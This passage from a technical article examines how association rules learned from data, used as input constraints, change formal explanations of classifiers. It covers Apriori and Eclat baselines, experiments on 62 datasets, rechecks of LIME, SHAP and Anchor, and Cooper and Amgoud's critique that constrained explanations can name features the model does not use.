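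The baselines were two classic association-rule algorithms, Apriori (1994) and Eclat (1997). Apriori first finds single feature values that occur often enough, then pairs, then triples. It can skip most combinations because adding a value never increases the number of matching rows, so a rare pair cannot be part of a common triple. Eclat keeps a list of the rows that contain each combination and compares these lists to build larger combinations. Both are still in use, and the software package *arules*, by Hahsler, Buchta and colleagues, included them in a version built in June 2026.

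Yu and colleagues set Eclat and Apriori to accept only rules with 100 per cent confidence. Eclat completed 58 of the 62 versions and Apriori 57, while the MaxSAT program completed all 62 and was at least as fast on the vast majority.

Eclat also produced more rules, because its rules cannot include "not". In the six census records, everyone except the two dropouts is married. The MaxSAT method can express this as one rule, "if Education is not Dropout, then Married". Eclat needs three, one each for high school, bachelor's and master's. The extra rules slowed down some of the later computations, but the explanations changed in much the same way with either set of rules. The choice of algorithm therefore matters less than the decision to treat every rule that has no exceptions as a constraint.

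### What 99 per cent accuracy means

On unseen rows, the rules had the following average accuracy:

| Conditions in the rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.22% |
| 2 | 99.35% |
| 3 | 99.29% |
| 4 | 99.16% |
| 5 | 99.06% |
| All rules | 99.08% |

Longer rules are only slightly less accurate than short ones. In the first version of the paper, Yu and colleagues also report that average accuracy was at least 94 per cent on every dataset.

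These accuracy figures can be high even when a rule is unreliable. The first version defines accuracy as $(I - E)/I$, where $I$ is the number of unseen rows and $E$ is the number that break the rule. (The published version mistakenly describes it as the share of rows that "violate" the rule.) A row can break a rule only if it meets the rule's conditions, so every row that doesn't meet them counts as correct. Suppose a rule's conditions fit 10 of 1,000 unseen rows, and its conclusion is false for 9 of those 10. Its accuracy is 99.1 per cent, although its confidence on the unseen data is only 10 per cent. Confidence on unseen rows would have been a better test, but Yu and colleagues don't report it.

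Having many rules is also a problem, because a proof that assumes all of them does not cover a person who breaks even one. If a dataset has about 2,100 rules and each is broken by about 0.9 per cent of unseen rows, the average unseen row breaks about 19.

This is a rough illustration, not a result from the paper. Both numbers are averages over many datasets, and multiplying them gives the right answer only if datasets with many rules have about the same accuracy as those with few. The 19 broken rules per record may also be very unevenly distributed. Among 1,000 unseen records there would be 19,000 violations. If they all came from odd records that break 500 rules each, only 38 records would be affected and the other 962 would satisfy every rule. If the violations were spread evenly, every record would break 19 rules.

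Yu and colleagues report the accuracy of individual rules, but not the share of unseen rows that satisfy every rule. Given their averages, that share could be almost anything from zero to about 99 per cent. It would be easy to compute and would show how many real people the constraints treat as impossible.

A single explanation usually needs only some of the rules, and its guarantee holds for every input that satisfies those rules. This lowers the risk that an input falls outside the guarantee, but the risk still adds up across rules. If an explanation relies on ten rules and each is broken by 0.9 per cent of people, up to 9 per cent of people break at least one.

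The record of the person who asks for an explanation may break a learned rule, although Yu and colleagues' proofs assume that the instance satisfies every rule. If a new applicant's record breaks a rule, the program should at least discard that rule before computing the explanation, because the record shows that the rule is false.

Yu and colleagues recommend the more general precaution of testing the rules on further data and removing those that are not accurate enough. This works well for rules that fail often. If 0.9 per cent of people break a rule, there is a 99 per cent chance that 500 new rows will include an exception. But if only one person in 10,000 breaks a rule, there is a 95 per cent chance that the same test will find no exception, and 2,000 such rules could together exclude up to a fifth of the population.

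## How learned constraints changed explanations on 62 datasets

Yu and colleagues used their learned rules to explain three kinds of classifier and compared the results with ordinary explanations of the same predictions. The "why" explanations became shorter and the "why not" explanations became longer. Both changes are improvements if the rules are true, but a false rule can make a "why" explanation false.

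### One query for both kinds of explanation

Gorji and Rubin had to convert a classifier into a decision diagram before they could add constraints, which limited them to small models. Yu and colleagues instead add the constraints to the question that the reasoner already answers. To test a set $Z$ of features, the reasoner looks for an input $x$ that satisfies

$$\Big[\bigwedge_{i \in Z} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge C(x) \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c$$

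This input must match the instance on the features in $Z$, obey every rule and get a different prediction. If no such input exists, $Z$ contains a constrained AXp. Otherwise, the features outside $Z$ contain a constrained CXp.

The only new part of the formula is $C(x)$. Each learned rule is already a clause, so it can go straight into the formula, and the procedure that drops features one at a time works as before. The method therefore applies to any classifier that can be translated into the reasoner's language.

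Written out, a constrained CXp is a set $Y$ of features, none of them superfluous, such that

$$\exists x \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge C(x) \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c$$

The only difference from an ordinary CXp is that the input with the other prediction must be an allowed one.

Yu and colleagues prove that the duality between AXps and CXps still holds if the instance satisfies the rules. The earlier argument applies because both kinds of explanation now refer to the same allowed inputs.

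### Why AXps shrink and CXps grow

Constraints remove impossible counterexamples. An AXp has to exclude every counterexample, so it may need fewer features when there are fewer of them. A CXp needs only one counterexample, but if the nearest ones are impossible, it may have to change more features to reach a possible one.

Every ordinary AXp contains a constrained one, as the tech company's shortlist illustrated. The containment is reversed for CXps, so every constrained CXp contains an ordinary one. Changing the features in a constrained CXp can produce an allowed input with a different prediction. That input is still available when there are no constraints, so the same features can change the prediction there too. Some of them may then be unnecessary, and removing those leaves an ordinary CXp. The shortest constrained CXp is therefore at least as long as the shortest ordinary one.

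Neither statement holds in reverse, and Yu and colleagues give a counterexample for each. In the first, a classifier accepts an input if at least two of the yes/no features $a$, $b$ and $c$ are true. The instance has $a$ and $b$ true and $c$ false, and its only ordinary AXp is $\{a, b\}$. If $a$ and $b$ are always true when $c$ is false, then $\{c\}$ is a constrained AXp, because $c$ being false guarantees that the other two are true. But no ordinary AXp contains $c$.

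In the same example, the constraint makes the CXps larger and the AXps smaller. Without the constraint, the CXps are $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$. With it, the classifier rejects only one allowed input, which has $a$ and $b$ false and $c$ true. That input differs from the instance in every feature, so the only CXp is $\{a, b, c\}$, and each feature is an AXp by itself.

The second counterexample is a classifier that reports whether the number of true features is odd or even. When its three features $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all true, the answer is odd and $\{a\}$ is an ordinary CXp. If a constraint requires $a = b$, those two features can only change together, and changing both leaves the answer the same. The only constrained CXp is then $\{c\}$, so $\{a\}$ disappears instead of growing into a larger CXp.

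Yu and colleagues write that such cases do not arise in practice, because they always found a constrained CXp that extends an ordinary one. But their theorem guarantees that every constrained CXp extends an ordinary one. To show that ordinary CXps don't disappear, they would have had to check that each ordinary CXp is contained in a constrained one.

### The separated man again

The census example needs two rules to show the full effect:

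- **Separation rule:** if Sex is Male and Relationship is Not in family, then Status is Separated.
- **Husband rule:** if Relationship is Husband, then Status is Married.

The separated man's explanations depend on which of them the reasoner assumes:

| Constraints | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|
| None | {Status, Relationship, Sex} | {Status}, {Relationship}, {Sex} |
| Separation rule | {Sex, Relationship} | {Sex}, {Relationship} |
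| Husband rule | {Sex, Status} | {Sex}, {Status} |
| Both | {Sex, Relationship}, {Sex, Status} | {Sex}, {Status, Relationship} |

With both rules, a man who is not in a family must be separated, so he cannot be married and the classifier predicts low income. A separated man cannot be a husband, so his sex and status are also enough to explain the prediction. The three-part explanation therefore splits into two shorter ones.

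{Sex} is still a CXp. {Status} and {Relationship} are no longer CXps on their own, because changing only Status gives a married man outside a family, changing only Relationship gives a separated husband, and the rules exclude both. Changing both features together gives an ordinary married husband, for whom the classifier predicts high income.

Yu and colleagues give {Status, Relationship} as the CXp under the separation rule alone. This is a slip, because that rule still allows a separated husband, so {Relationship} is enough. Their point holds once we add the husband rule, which they also extract from the six records.

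Changing the features in a constrained CXp, as in an ordinary one, can change the prediction but is not guaranteed to. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) therefore proposes explanations that also give new values for those features, with a proof that these values change the prediction.

### Sizes before and after

The experiment used the same 62 versions of 24 public datasets as the tests of rule learning. For each version, Yu and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on 80 per cent of the rows:

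- decision lists
- boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees (here 25 trees per class, each at most three questions deep)
- binarised neural networks, whose weights and internal signals take only two values (the largest had hidden layers of 64, 32, 24 and 2 neurons).

Average accuracy on the remaining rows was about 76 per cent for the first two and 80 per cent for the networks. For each of these test rows, Yu and colleagues computed up to 20 of the smallest AXps and CXps, with and without the learned rules, which they limited to five conditions each.

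They give detailed results for *adult*, two datasets on reoffending (*compas* and *recidivism*), and one on loans (*lending*). The table shows the average number of features in the smallest explanation.

| Dataset | Classifier | AXp before | AXp after | CXp before | CXp after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| | boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
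| | neural network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| compas | decision list | 5.65 | 3.74 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| | boosted trees | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| | neural network | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| lending | decision list | 5.30 | 4.30 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| | boosted trees | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| | neural network | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| recidivism | decision list | 9.51 | 5.58 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
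| | boosted trees | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |
| | neural network | 7.01 | 4.01 | 1.42 | 1.82 |

AXps shrank by 10 to 60 per cent in all twelve cases. They shrank least for boosted trees on *lending*, where explanations had only two features to begin with. CXps grew in all twelve cases. Before the rules were added, changing a single feature was enough to flip almost any decision-list prediction, but many of those changes broke a rule.

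Some individual results were more extreme. The smallest AXp fell from 14 features to 2 for some decision lists and from 17 to 2 for some neural networks. The smallest CXp rose from 1 feature to 14 for some decision lists and from 1 to 15 for some boosted trees.

A "why not" answer that changes 14 features describes a different person, so it is of little use as advice. It may still be correct if those features really do depend on one another, but the rules could also be too strict. A couple of thousand rules without exceptions might fit a small dataset so closely that they allow few inputs beyond its rows. The nearest allowed input with a different prediction would then be another row in the dataset.

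The measurements may also be flawed, because Yu and colleagues explained every test row and mention no check that these rows satisfy the learned rules. If a test row breaks a rule about two features, no allowed input has those two values, so they would trivially guarantee the prediction. The row's smallest "AXp" would then have at most two features and would not explain the prediction. Its CXps would also grow, because they would have to fix the broken rule as well as change the prediction.

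This problem could account for some of the shrinkage if the rules came only from the training rows, but it cannot arise if they came from all the rows, including the test rows. In a later experiment on tree-based classifiers, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues discarded the test rows that broke a rule, and the explanations still became shorter (*Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, 2025).

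### Time

The average time to compute one explanation, in milliseconds, was as follows:

| Classifier | AXp before | AXp after | CXp before | CXp after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Boosted trees | 80 | 82 | 97 | 151 |
| Neural network | 196 | 152 | 179 | 199 |

The full version of the paper describes AXp computation as significantly faster for all three classifiers, but these averages show no gain for boosted trees. CXps took longer to compute in every case. Yu and colleagues attribute the slowdown for decision lists to the new CXps being larger, which requires more calls to the reasoner. All the averages are at most 0.2 seconds, so computation time is not an obstacle for models of this size.

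### What a false rule does

The separation rule rests on only one of the six printed census records, and the full dataset contradicts it. That dataset, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census Income* (1996), has 48,842 records from the 1994 census. The first 100 rows of a public copy, Hugging Face's *uci adult income*, include 15 men who are not in a family, and none of them is separated. Nine have never married, five are divorced, and one is married with an absent spouse.

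According to the explanation {Sex, Relationship}, the toy classifier should predict low income for all 15. It does so for 14 of them, because it treats never-married and divorced men in the same way as separated ones. But if "married, spouse absent" counts as Married, the classifier's first rule applies to the 32-year-old and the prediction is high. The explanation is false for him. (His actual income was low, but the explanation is about the classifier's prediction.)

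A false rule therefore makes an AXp wrong only if some exception to the rule also gets a different prediction. This makes wrong explanations rarer but harder to notice. Here the rule is wrong about all 15 men, but the explanation is wrong about only one of them.

The ordinary AXp {Status, Relationship, Sex} has no such problem. It requires the status to be Separated, so it doesn't apply to the 32-year-old.

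False rules affect CXps differently. A false rule can hide a simpler answer to "why not?", but it cannot make the remaining answers false. For example, the separation rule removed the CXp {Status} because it treats a married man outside a family as impossible, although such men exist. The longer CXp {Status, Relationship} is still correct, because changing those two features can flip the prediction whether or not the rule is true.

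Yu and colleagues could have measured how often learned rules lead to false AXps by searching for test rows that match an explanation but get a different prediction.

### Reporting which rules an explanation used

The full version of the paper, though not the shorter one published at AAAI, has an algorithm that finds the rules behind a given AXp. It works in the same way as the search for the AXp itself, but it drops rules instead of features:

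1. Check whether the AXp guarantees the prediction without any rules. If so, report that it used none.
2. Otherwise, start with all the rules and remove one.
3. If the guarantee still holds, leave that rule out for good. If not, put it back.
4. Repeat for every other rule and report those that remain.

For {Sex, Relationship}, the algorithm discards the husband rule and reports the separation rule. The reader then sees that the prediction is low because the person is a man who is not in a family, assuming that all such men are separated. The reader can reject that assumption because some of these men have never married. Without the separation rule, the reasoner would return {Sex, Status}, which depends only on husbands being married.

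The algorithm also spares readers from having to judge the dataset's other rules, since the guarantee doesn't depend on them.

How much it helps in practice depends on whether people can judge the reported rules. To see which rules mattered, Yu and colleagues removed the limit of five conditions and recorded the length of the rules that had shortened an AXp. For decision lists, the percentages were as follows:

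| Conditions | adult | compas | lending | recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 | 55.4 | 43.4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 3.3 | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 9.3 | 20.3 |
| 7 | 0.8 | – | 1.1 | 8.7 |

(The published figures for *recidivism* add up to only 97 per cent.)

More than half of the useful rules for *compas* have a single condition, like "if Husband, then Married", which a reader can assess at a glance. For *recidivism*, more than four-fifths have at least four conditions. Few people could say whether a rule that combines age band, previous convictions and three other facts has exceptions, and they can't find out from the dataset because it contains no exceptions to the rule.

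The list of rules may also not be unique. If either of two rules would support the explanation, the algorithm drops whichever it tries to remove first and reports the other. It would make sense to try removing the least credible rules first, such as those that few rows support, so that an explanation depends on them only when necessary.

Yu and colleagues suggest that a similar algorithm could find the rules behind a CXp. However, removing a rule never invalidates a CXp, so repeating the steps above would discard every rule. The algorithm would instead have to test which rules exclude the smaller CXps. For {Status, Relationship}, the separation rule excludes {Status} and the husband rule excludes {Relationship}.

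### Whether shorter explanations are easier to understand

Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that shorter explanations are "presumably easier to interpret by humans". They define interpretability as conciseness and measure only that, so their experiment provides no evidence about human understanding. Studies of other kinds of explanation give mixed results.

Some people prefer short explanations. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) reports a study of scheduling decisions in which 64 per cent of one group and 81 per cent of another found the shorter of two explanations easier to understand. But in *Explainable agency* (2024), participants generally rated a more complex explanation higher than a more abstract one. Leaving out background knowledge, such as the fact that 35 degrees is hotter than 25, did not significantly change their ratings.

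*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) had 99 people study explained examples of flowers, mushrooms and cacti and then classify new ones, whereas the studies above asked for opinions. Some explanations left out details that made no difference among the examples, such as spiky leaves when every flower had them. Others merged values that had the same effect, for example by giving a plant's habitat as "water or mud".

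Merging values made people significantly more accurate, but leaving out details did not. Leaving out details did save time, since people whose explanations had both changes answered faster than those whose explanations only had merged values. Only 15 people saw explanations that left out details without merging values, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

Leaving out details is the closer parallel to what constraints do to an AXp, since both remove a condition that the remaining information already implies. But with a learned rule, the reader may not know why the condition is unnecessary. A graduate can work out that anyone who took AI also took Probability, but a reader of a shortened explanation of a reoffending prediction may need to see a five-condition rule to understand it. The number of features in an AXp doesn't include the effort of reading that rule.

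## Re-checking LIME, SHAP and Anchor under learned constraints

LIME, SHAP and Anchor don't prove that their explanations are correct, but a reasoner can check them by searching for counterexamples. An early check found counterexamples to most of the explanations. Yu and colleagues argued that such checks are too harsh if they count impossible inputs as counterexamples. When they used their learned rules to exclude such inputs, far more explanations passed.

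### How the three explainers work

LIME generates altered versions of an instance, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. Each feature's coefficient indicates how strongly that feature pushes towards or away from the prediction.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the classifier's average output over inputs that match the instance on the features in $S$, counting 1 for the predicted class and 0 for any other. With $m$ features, Marques-Silva's survey gives the score of feature $i$ as

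$$\sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{F} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all features. This is the average rise in $v$ when feature $i$ becomes fixed, over every order in which one could fix the features.

The toy classifier predicts low income for a quarter of all inputs. If all combinations of values are equally likely, fixing all the separated man's values raises the average prediction from 0.25 to 1. SHAP divides this rise of 0.75 into 0.37 for Sex, 0.22 for Status, 0.16 for Relationship and zero for the other three features.

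Anchor returns an if-then rule instead of scores. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a search that starts with an empty rule and adds one of the instance's feature values at a time. The search stops when there is high statistical confidence that at least 95 per cent of sampled inputs that satisfy the rule get the same prediction as the instance. For tabular data, each sample combines the values named in the rule with the remaining values from a real record.

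### What counts as correct

A reasoner needs a set of features to test. Anchor already produces one, but LIME and SHAP produce lists of scores. Yu and colleagues converted each list into a set by keeping every feature whose score has the sign that supports the prediction. For the separated man, this turns the SHAP scores into {Status, Relationship, Sex}, which is also his AXp.

An explanation is correct if it has no counterexample. When the learned rules apply, only inputs that satisfy them count as counterexamples. A correct explanation may include unnecessary features, so this is the test for a weak abductive explanation (weak AXp).

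The test is stricter than what the explainers are designed to guarantee. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an anchor as a condition under which changes to the other features do not matter, and *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that an anchor should therefore pass as an AXp. But under Ribeiro and colleagues' formal definition, the prediction has to stay the same in only 95 per cent of cases, so an anchor can satisfy it and still have counterexamples.

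LIME can produce good approximations, although it isn't designed to find a sufficient set of features. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), LIME's average error on the *adult* dataset was 0.144, close to the 0.152 of two newly proposed methods. An explanation that is incorrect in Yu and colleagues' sense may still be a good approximation, but its features don't guarantee the prediction.

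### The verdict without constraints

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked LIME and Anchor explanations of boosted trees over the whole feature space. They set LIME to return as many features as a formal explanation of the same prediction contained. The table shows the share of explanations with a counterexample.

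| Dataset | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| adult | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| lending | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| compas | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| german (credit risk) | 85.3% | 99.7% |

Some counterexamples are real data points. In a small animal-classification example, Anchor explained why a pit viper is classified as a reptile by its lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. Rules learned from that dataset could not make this explanation correct, because every animal in the data satisfies them, including the toad.

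Some counterexamples are inputs that the rules exclude. For example, a separated husband would make {Status, Sex} fail the check without rules, but the explanation would pass once a rule requires husbands to be married.

### The verdict with learned rules

Yu and colleagues ran all three explainers with default settings on the decision lists, boosted trees and binarised neural networks from their main experiment. The table gives the average share of correct explanations. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows the proportional drop in the failure rate when the rules apply.

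| Explainer | Classifier | Without rules | With rules | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | decision list | 6.06% | 31.06% | 27% |
| | boosted trees | 38.26% | 60.63% | 36% |
| | neural network | 8.2% | 47.88% | 43% |
| SHAP | decision list | 49.47% | 91.72% | 84% |
| | boosted trees | 72.89% | 93.75% | 77% |
| | neural network | 58.89% | 95.0% | 88% |
| Anchor | decision list | 24.03% | 73.85% | 66% |
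| | boosted trees | 13.85% | 73.0% | 69% |
| | neural network | 6.57% | 70.1% | 68% |

Learned rules can only remove counterexamples, so applying them could not have increased the number of failures, but the reduction was large. About two-thirds of Anchor's failures and more than three-quarters of SHAP's depended entirely on inputs that break a learned rule. If those inputs are impossible, much of the earlier criticism of these explainers was unfair.

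Even under the learned constraints, more than a quarter of anchors and at least 39 per cent of LIME's explanations have a counterexample. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* describes these results as less negative than the earlier ones, but still says that heuristic explanations of this kind are unlikely to help people trust AI.

### Correct but too long

The reasoner could shorten the vast majority of the correct explanations, often by a lot. The rules let it shorten them further because they can make a feature redundant, as they did with Relationship in SHAP's explanation of the separated man.

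For Anchor, this differs from the 2019 check, where about 90% or more of Anchor's correct explanations on *adult*, *lending* and *compas* were already minimal. That check used no rules that could make features redundant, and it covered fewer datasets and only boosted trees.

Length also affects the correctness scores. Adding features to an explanation can only remove counterexamples, and the whole instance is always a correct explanation. Keeping every feature whose sign supports the prediction can produce a long list, so part of SHAP's lead may come from length rather than a better choice of features. A comparison with randomly chosen sets of the same length would show how much of the lead is due to length, but Yu and colleagues don't report one.

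The formal reasoner was faster than the heuristic explainers on most of these models, so speed, the usual justification for heuristics, doesn't apply there. For a decision list, LIME and Anchor took about 4 seconds per explanation and SHAP took 43, while the reasoner took a few milliseconds. For a neural network, SHAP took three minutes and the reasoner took 0.2 seconds or less. SHAP was faster only on boosted trees, at 6 milliseconds. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), which used other neural networks, Anchor was faster than the formal method, but at most 25 per cent of Anchor's explanations were sufficient.

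### Why the new scores may be too generous

Yu and colleagues write that the scores computed with rules better reflect reality, "assuming that this knowledge is valid". A false rule removes genuine counterexamples, as the separation rule did for the explanation {Sex, Relationship}.

Test rows that break a rule could also inflate the scores, because any explanation that includes all of the broken rule's features passes automatically. Longer explanations are more likely to include them all, so this error, if it occurs, would favour SHAP.

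Unseen real records could show how often the rules hide genuine counterexamples:

1. Collect the explanations that fail without the rules and pass with them.
2. For each one, find records that match it and that played no part in learning the rules.
3. Run the classifier on those records.

Any record that matches the explanation but has a different prediction is a real counterexample, so the explanation should have failed the check. If there are no such records, the higher score is more credible, though long explanations may match too few records to tell.

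Ribeiro and colleagues ran a similar check on Anchor, but without any rules. They generated anchors for three kinds of classifier and applied them to unseen records. For boosted trees, records that matched an anchor got the predicted class 96.2 per cent of the time on *adult*, 94.8 per cent on *recidivism* and 99.3 per cent on *lending*.

These numbers, which look far better than the 2019 results for the same datasets, measure something different. An anchor that matches 100 real records and is wrong about four of them scores 96 per cent, but those four records are counterexamples, so the anchor should fail the reasoner's check under any true set of rules.

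An average precision of 96.2 per cent on real records could mean that 73 per cent of anchors have no exceptions and the rest are right 86 per cent of the time, which would fit Yu and colleagues' score for Anchor on boosted trees. It could also mean that nearly every anchor has a few exceptions, in which case their score is much too high. Deciding between the two would require the precision of each anchor.

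On *adult*, an average anchor for boosted trees applied to 9.7 per cent of unseen records, so it would match about 97 of 1,000 new records. If an anchor is wrong for 1 per cent of the people it describes, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one of those 97 records would contain an error.

### Comparisons since then

Later comparisons of solver-based and heuristic explanations have not resolved the question. In *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) use a solver to find a short explanation with as few errors as possible on a sample of inputs. Their explanations had a lower error rate than Anchor's on all 25 datasets, for example 19 per cent against 44 per cent on census data.

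However, the comparison measured errors on random combinations of one-hot features. When an attribute has three bands, only three of the eight combinations of its features are possible. For *iris*, which has four measurements per flower, about 2 per cent of random inputs could describe a flower, and the share falls quickly as attributes are added. Anchor chooses its rules using partly real records, so the comparison tests it on inputs very unlike those it was designed for.

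*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) looks for contradictory anchors, which overlap but give different predictions, and finds such pairs for every dataset and model it tests. Since the classifier gives only one prediction for an input that matches both anchors, at least one of them must have a counterexample. But that input could be impossible, so constraints would matter here too.

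*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) compares formal explanations with Anchor only on speed and length. It leaves out correctness because its formal explanations are correct by construction.

### Heuristic explainers also use unrealistic inputs

Like formal explanations, Anchor can rely on impossible inputs. Suppose it tests the rule "separated and male" and builds its samples from the six census records printed by Yu and colleagues. It keeps those two values fixed and copies the rest from each record. The first record produces a separated husband and the next three produce separated men listed as wives, so only two of the six samples could describe real people.

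The classifier predicts low income for every sample except the separated husband, so the rule scores 83 per cent. Because this is below the 95 per cent threshold, Anchor would add another condition. The impossible sample therefore makes the explanation longer, as it does in an AXp.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how often LIME's samples are unrealistic, using six features from the *adult* dataset. A detector that compares each sample with the nearest real records flagged 35.9 per cent of LIME's samples as anomalous, compared with 10.1 per cent of real records it had not seen before. Only 0.2 per cent of LIME's samples broke a physical limit, such as a negative age or more than 168 working hours in a week.

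Neither figure measures how many samples contain contradictory values. Each physical limit applies to a single feature, so the limits allow a record that lists someone as both separated and a husband. The detector may also miss such contradictions because it measures only distance. When Burger shuffled all the features among similar records, which can create contradictions, the share of flagged samples rose only from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent.

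The choice of samples strongly affects the explanation. When LIME used real records similar to the instance instead of its own samples, the feature it ranked most important changed in 90 per cent of cases. Drawing a second set of real records changed that feature in only 8 per cent. LIME's predictions for nearby real people were also less accurate with its own samples, with an average squared error of 0.017, compared with 0.006 when it used real records. Burger cautions that the two kinds of sample differ in several ways, including how widely they are spread, so unrealistic combinations may not be the main cause.

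*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that SHAP and LIME both evaluate models on inputs unlike the data. Researchers have shown that relying on such inputs makes heuristic explainers open to manipulation.

Ribeiro and colleagues listed realistic sampling as an unsolved problem in 2018, and newer versions of LIME try to address it. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to replace words with others that fit, because deleting words leaves broken sentences. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) fills in the hidden parts of an image with plausible content, which takes more computing time than ordinary LIME. These methods make impossible samples less likely but, unlike an input constraint, don't rule them out.

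## Explanations that name features the model does not use

A constrained AXp can name a feature that the model never uses, because a constraint links that feature to one the model does use. Cooper and Amgoud raised this objection at the ECAI conference in 2023. They also proposed a stricter definition that gives priority to explanations that apply to a wider range of allowed inputs.

### How an unread feature gets into an explanation

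Cooper and Amgoud's smallest example is a model that has two yes/no features and reads only the first. They leave the features unnamed, but the constraint between them has the same form as "only women can be pregnant". The model could therefore be one that approves a medicine for everyone who is not pregnant and ignores their sex. The constraint leaves three kinds of patient:

| Patient | Prediction |
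|---|---|
| man, not pregnant | approve |
| woman, not pregnant | approve |
| woman, pregnant | refuse |

The man's only ordinary AXp is {not pregnant}, but he has two constrained AXps, {not pregnant} and {man}. The second gives a valid guarantee, since the constraint rules out pregnant men and the model therefore approves all men. It still explains the decision poorly, because the model doesn't use whether someone is a man. Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous.

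Without input constraints, an AXp cannot contain a feature the model does not use. Suppose that freeing such a feature allowed a counterexample. Restoring the feature's old value would not change the prediction, so the restored input would also be a counterexample, and it would have been allowed before the feature was freed. The procedure can therefore always drop the feature. Constraints break this argument because the restored input may be impossible. For example, freeing "man" allows a pregnant woman as a counterexample, but changing her sex back gives a pregnant man, whom the constraint excludes.

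Identification numbers are an extreme case. *Coverage-based explanations for classifiers*, a 2022 set of slides by Cooper and Amgoud, lists among its everyday constraints that a social security number determines a surname. If the constraints tie each number to all of its owner's details, the number alone guarantees every prediction about that person, whichever features the model uses. A program that learns rules from data could easily produce such constraints. In a dataset with an identification column, the rule "if the number is 4711, then Married" has no exceptions, because only one row has that number. To prevent this, someone has to delete the column before the program learns the rules.

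### How a protected feature can disappear

This matters for detecting discrimination. Suppose a lender's model uses only Sex, approving every man and refusing every woman, and the constraints include "if Husband, then Male". The model's approval of a husband then has two constrained AXps, {Male} and {Husband}.

Most tools return only one explanation. If the procedure tries to drop Sex first, it finds no counterexample, because every allowed husband is male. It then drops Sex, has to keep Relationship, and returns {Husband}. The applicant would conclude that being a husband decided the outcome. An auditor who counted how often Sex appears in the explanations would underestimate its influence, even though it is the only feature the model uses. The ordinary AXp is {Male} regardless of the order.

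The rule about husbands doesn't have to be false for this to happen, so testing the rules on more data would not help.

### Duplicates, and 252 needless explanations

Constraints can also make one explanation redundant given another. Cooper and Amgoud describe a model that outputs "yes" for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, {woman} and {pregnant} are both AXps, with or without a constraint that excludes pregnant men. Without the constraint, neither is redundant, because {woman} also applies to women who are not pregnant and {pregnant} to pregnant men. Once pregnant men are excluded, {woman} applies to everyone {pregnant} applies to, so {pregnant} is redundant.

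The number of needless explanations can be very large. In another of their examples, a model with $n$ yes/no features uses only the last one, and a constraint makes that feature true exactly when at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ of the others are true. With 11 features, the first ten could record whether a candidate answered each exam question correctly, and the last, Pass, would be true if at least five answers were correct.

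Consider a candidate who answered everything correctly. The ordinary AXp is {Pass}. Under the constraint, any five correct answers guarantee a pass and therefore the prediction, while four do not. Every set of five questions is thus a constrained AXp, and there are

$$\binom{n-1}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor} = \binom{10}{5} = 252$$

of them, in addition to {Pass}. With 21 features there are 184,756, and with 31 there are about 155 million. (Cooper and Amgoud print $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$, which would give 462 for 11 features, but there are only $n-1$ questions to choose from.)

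A tool that computes a single explanation can still pick a needless one. If it tries removing the 11 features one at a time in random order, it keeps Pass only when it has already dropped at least six questions, which happens in 5 of 11 cases. In the other 6, it drops Pass and returns five questions that the model does not use.

### Preferring explanations that cover more

Cooper and Amgoud attribute the problem to the definition of a constrained AXp, which accounts for only one of the two effects of constraints. Constraints make some inputs impossible, and the definition leaves these out of the proof. Constraints also make some conditions imply others, as "pregnant" implies "woman", but the definition does not account for these implications when comparing explanations.

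The remedy relies on coverage, the set of allowed inputs to which an explanation applies. For a set $X$ of features of the instance $v$,

$$\text{cov}(X) = \Big\{x \in \mathbb{F} : C(x) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big\}$$

If one condition implies another, its coverage lies inside the other's. Cooper and Amgoud use this to define three kinds of explanation:

- A **basic** coverage-based explanation guarantees the prediction over the allowed inputs, and no other set of the instance's values that does so covers all the same inputs and more.
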